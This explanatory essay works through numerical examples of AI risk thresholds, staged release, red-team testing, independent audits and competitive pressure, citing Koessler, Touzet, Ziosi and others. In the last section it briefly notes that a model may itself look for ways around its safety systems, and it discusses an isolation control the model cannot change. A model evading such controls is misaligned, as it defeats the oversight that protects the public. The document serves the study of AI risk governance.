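Harm depends on more than capability, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to start with a *risk threshold*, a limit on the probability and severity of harm, and use it to help set their capability thresholds.

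A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how each capability could lead to harm and find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit on expected harm is $2 million a year. Analysts estimate $0.3 million for a model that can exploit known software flaws and $6 million for one that can also discover new ones. The ability to discover new flaws becomes the capability threshold. Staff can test each model for it without repeating the whole risk calculation.

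Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for further tests. This is weaker than a ban, but setting the threshold in advance helps prevent a company from seeing its estimate first and then deciding that the risk is acceptable.

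Other industries offer little help in choosing the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits that range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Shipping regulators used aviation to calculate how much benefit should justify one expected death, and they measured benefit by airline revenue. Measuring benefit by revenue would undervalue an AI system that helped scientists make discoveries from which other people profited.

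The limit must also specify which harms it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company applied a $2 million limit separately to five kinds of harm, a model could pass with almost $10 million in total expected harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express in the same units as the cost of a cyber attack.

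### One release judged by three rules

Suppose releasing a model could lead to a disaster costing $10 billion. The evaluators aren't sure how well its safeguards would resist a determined attacker. They give 90% credence (degree of belief) to a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of disaster, and 10% credence to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance.

If the lower chance is right, expected harm is $0.1 million a year, and if the higher one is right, it is $10 million. The central estimate is $0.1 million, because the lower chance is much more likely to be right. The mean is 0.9 × $0.1 million + 0.1 × $10 million, or $1.09 million. Here is how the release does under three possible rules:

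- *Expected harm of at most $2 million a year.* The release passes whether the company uses the central estimate or the mean.
- *Expected harm of at most $0.5 million a year.* The release passes on the central estimate but fails on the mean.
- *At most 5% credence in a yearly chance of disaster above 1 in 10,000.* The release fails, because the evaluators give 10% credence to a chance of 1 in 1,000.

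A company that uses the mean would reject this release under the $0.5 million limit without giving the tail extra weight. The credence rule matters when the mean is within the limit, as it is when the limit is $2 million.

The credence rule would be dangerous on its own, however. Suppose the evaluators gave 4% credence to a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 10, and 96% to a chance of 1 in 100,000. The release would pass, although its expected harm would be about $40 million a year. Like a quantile, the rule also doesn't account for the size of the disaster. It makes more sense when it is combined with a limit on mean harm and applied to disasters above a stated size.

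If a system fails the credence rule, the evaluators can treat that as a reason to investigate further, and the company doesn't necessarily have to abandon the release.

### Caps, staged release and more testing

Suppose the company limits use of the model to a fifth of what it had planned, and the chance of disaster falls in proportion. The mean drops to about $0.22 million, which is below both limits. But the evaluators still give 10% credence to a chance of 1 in 5,000, so the release fails the credence rule.

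Capping use reduces the chance of disaster proportionally only if each user adds a little risk. A skilled attacker may need just one account, and a cap does not stop a thief who copies the model. Checking customers' identities and excluding the few dangerous ones could reduce the risk more than turning away four-fifths of ordinary customers.

The company could instead begin with a twentieth of the planned use for three months. The two estimates of the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20,000 a year, and this first stage would pass all three rules. The company would still have to decide about the full release, and three months without a disaster would barely help, because the chance of that is more than 99.99% under either estimate.

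Near misses, which Koessler and colleagues want companies to record, are much more informative. Suppose the company would see an average of three serious breaches of its safeguards during the first stage if the higher chance is right, and 0.03 if the lower one is right. The probability of seeing none is 5% in the first case and 97% in the second. If the company sees none, the credence in the higher chance falls from 10% to 0.6% by Bayes' theorem, and the mean for a full release falls to $0.16 million. If it sees exactly one, the credence rises to 36% and the mean to $3.7 million.

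More testing before release could also help. Suppose outside testers attack the safeguards for three months. They have an 80% chance of finding a serious weakness if the higher estimate of the chance of disaster is right, and a 10% chance if the lower one is. Overall, they have an 83% chance of finding none. The table shows the results if the company makes no repairs.

| Situation | Mean harm per year | Credence in a chance above 1 in 10,000 | $2 million limit, mean | $0.5 million limit, mean | Credence rule |
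|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | $1.09 million | 10% | passes | fails | fails |
| Use capped at a fifth | $0.22 million | 10% | passes | passes | fails |
| First stage, a twentieth of use | $0.05 million | zero | passes | passes | passes |
| Full release after a stage with no breaches | $0.16 million | 0.6% | passes | passes | passes |
| Full release after a stage with one breach | $3.7 million | 36% | fails | fails | fails |
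| Full release after testers find nothing | $0.34 million | 2.4% | passes | passes | passes |
| Full release after testers find a weakness | $4.8 million | 47% | fails | fails | fails |

The central estimate meets both dollar limits in every row. After the testers find a serious weakness, the lower chance of disaster is still slightly more likely to be right, at 53%. A company that used the central estimate could therefore release the model without repairing the safeguards that outside testers had broken.

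### What a delay costs

Testing the model for three months also delays its benefits. Suppose its benefits to everyone are worth $5 million a year. Releasing it now has an expected net benefit of $3.91 million a year, so the delay costs about $1 million.

Suppose the company can repair any weakness the testers find, and the repair lowers the yearly chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000. Averaged over both test results, expected harm falls from $1.09 million a year to about $0.3 million. The saving of $0.79 million a year makes up for the delay after about 15 months of use.

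If the benefits were $50 million a year, the delay would cost $12 million, and making up for it would take more than 15 years. Few models are likely to stay in use that long, so on expected value alone the company should release the model immediately, even though it fails two of the rules. Someone who thinks a $10 billion disaster is five times as bad as its dollar cost would favor the delay, because it would make up for its cost in less than three years.

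A staged release can lower the cost of waiting. The company could first release the model to the customers who need it most while testing continues. If the benefits are $5 million a year and those customers receive a third of them, the testing pays off after about nine months instead of 15.

These figures should count benefits to society, which can differ greatly from the developer's revenue. The developer may lose far more from a delay than society does if customers can use a similar model from another company in the meantime. The developer also earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators are better placed than companies to set the limits.

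### Whether the numbers are too precise

Nobody can measure a 10% credence in a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and make estimates look more exact than they are. A company might use a figure like $1.09 million to rank risks that its analysts can't reliably tell apart.

The evaluators can check how much the invented numbers matter. If the credence in the higher chance is anywhere from 6% to 19%, all three rules give the same results as they do at 10%. So the evaluators need to agree only that the right figure is in that range.

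The result is more sensitive to the higher chance itself. If that chance were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the mean would be $2.09 million, above the $2 million limit, and the release would fail. Few evaluators could confidently tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000, so the company learns very little from a pass. The credence rule gives the same result in both cases, because both chances are far above 1 in 10,000.

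A safety margin is another way to deal with rough numbers. If the company had to stay below half the $2 million limit, the release would narrowly fail. The mean already includes the evaluators' doubts about the safeguards, so the margin shouldn't count them again. It should cover what the evaluators left out, such as abilities that their tests failed to reveal.

Describing a risk in words instead of numbers doesn't make the judgement more accurate. Two people can agree that a disaster is "unlikely" when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 100,000. If evaluators have no idea which figure is closer to the truth, using words is more honest, but then they can't claim to know that the risk is acceptable.

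### Who makes the estimate and who checks it

A developer that wanted to release the model could lower its credence in the higher chance from 10% to 4%, and no experiment could easily prove the new figure wrong. The mean would then fall to just under $0.5 million, and the release would pass all three rules.

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would partly answer an objection from Khlaaf and Myers West, who argue that AI companies have taken over decisions about how much risk society should accept. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy the expert's role ends with measuring the risk. Under the proposal, developers would still measure the risk but would no longer decide how much is acceptable.

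Independent auditors need more than the mean probability. If the developer publishes both of the probabilities it considers possible, an auditor can ask why it gives the higher one a weight of 10% and what evidence would change that weight.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest splitting an estimate among several people, which would give each person less influence over the final result. For a biological attack, five assessors could each estimate AI's effect on one factor: the idea, the materials, the production, the formulation or the release. But this won't remove a bias that all five share. If each assessor's estimate is 20% too low, multiplying the estimates gives only about a third of the correct result.

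The auditors may not be independent either. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have often chosen and paid their own auditors and decided what those auditors could examine, and have sometimes kept the power to block publication. Proposed remedies include a pool of money for audits, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors may also need access to a model's internal workings, which increases the risk that someone steals the model. A regulator could have them work in a secure facility, though that would make audits slower and more expensive.

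### When competitors go ahead anyway

A company's fear of falling behind can also weaken a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, argue that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse to accept more danger. They point out that Americans set strict safety standards for nuclear technology during an actual arms race. In their view, hasty adoption could even weaken national security, because AI models give an enemy new ways to attack the systems that use them.

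Anthropic's policy change fits part of this argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone because, if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

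Anthropic's reasoning can be correct for one company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose a competitor will release an equally dangerous model in a month, and an attacker could use either. If the first company held back its model, it would prevent only one month of expected harm, or about $90,000. After that, the public would still face expected harm of $1.09 million a year. If every company expects the others to go ahead, none has much reason to wait.

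Koessler and colleagues warn about this problem when companies measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk matters to the decision because a company can't prevent harm that will happen anyway. But some baselines can hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model is 20% riskier than the one before, ten releases multiply the risk by about six, although no single increase looks alarming.

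A company could publish both figures and apply its limit to the total risk. If competition led it to release a model that exceeded the limit, it would have to say so and explain why. The limit would stay the same, and regulators would see how often competition was the reason. A regulator could also apply one limit to every company in its country, so that none could gain an advantage by ignoring it. Applying one limit across countries would require an international agreement. Anthropic has promised to follow stricter rules when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same.

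### Adversaries and systems that change

People who attack an AI model look for ways around its safety systems, and the model itself may do so too, whereas a reactor does not. Touzet and colleagues add that engineers design a reactor from known physical principles, while developers train a model without fully understanding how it works. A model also has so many possible uses that its possible accidents are much harder to list than a reactor's.

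An estimate can therefore go out of date quickly. Suppose attackers get better at using the model and the chance of disaster doubles every four months. The mean starts at $1.09 million a year and exceeds the $2 million limit after about three and a half months. Averaged over the first year, it is about $3.7 million. A company could give each estimate an expiry date and repeat the tests before then. It would also need to be able to withdraw the model, which is impossible once it has let anyone download a copy.

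Adversaries make losses harder to estimate, but the estimates can still be useful. Touzet and colleagues note that cybersecurity analysts already estimate yearly losses from attackers who adapt to new defences. These analysts often assume that different losses are independent and that extreme ones are very rare, and both assumptions can lead them to underestimate the tail. A company that uses these methods for AI should check those assumptions first.

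Touzet and colleagues don't want AI safety to depend on probabilities alone. They found that all five industries they examined also had requirements that apply regardless of probability. For instance, an aircraft must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment during take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept calculated probabilities as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them.

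Touzet and colleagues argue that the most severe harms from AI must be proven to have zero probability. They acknowledge that nobody can provide such a proof for current models, so strictly requiring one would stop the release of these models. Some people would welcome that, but it would also mean losing the models' benefits. Even a valid proof would apply only if its assumptions about the computer, the users and the outside world were true. As Ord and colleagues argued about physics experiments, the chance that an argument is flawed can be much larger than the risk calculated from it.

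A more modest requirement would be a control that inspectors can check directly, such as a separate system that cuts a model off from outside networks and that the model can't change. Suppose this control would stop nine out of ten disasters, whichever estimate of their frequency is right. The two possible chances of disaster would fall to 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year, and the mean to $0.11 million. The release would then pass all three rules, though it would only just pass the credence rule. If an attacker who defeated the model's other safeguards could also disable this control, the evaluators would have to go back to the original estimate.
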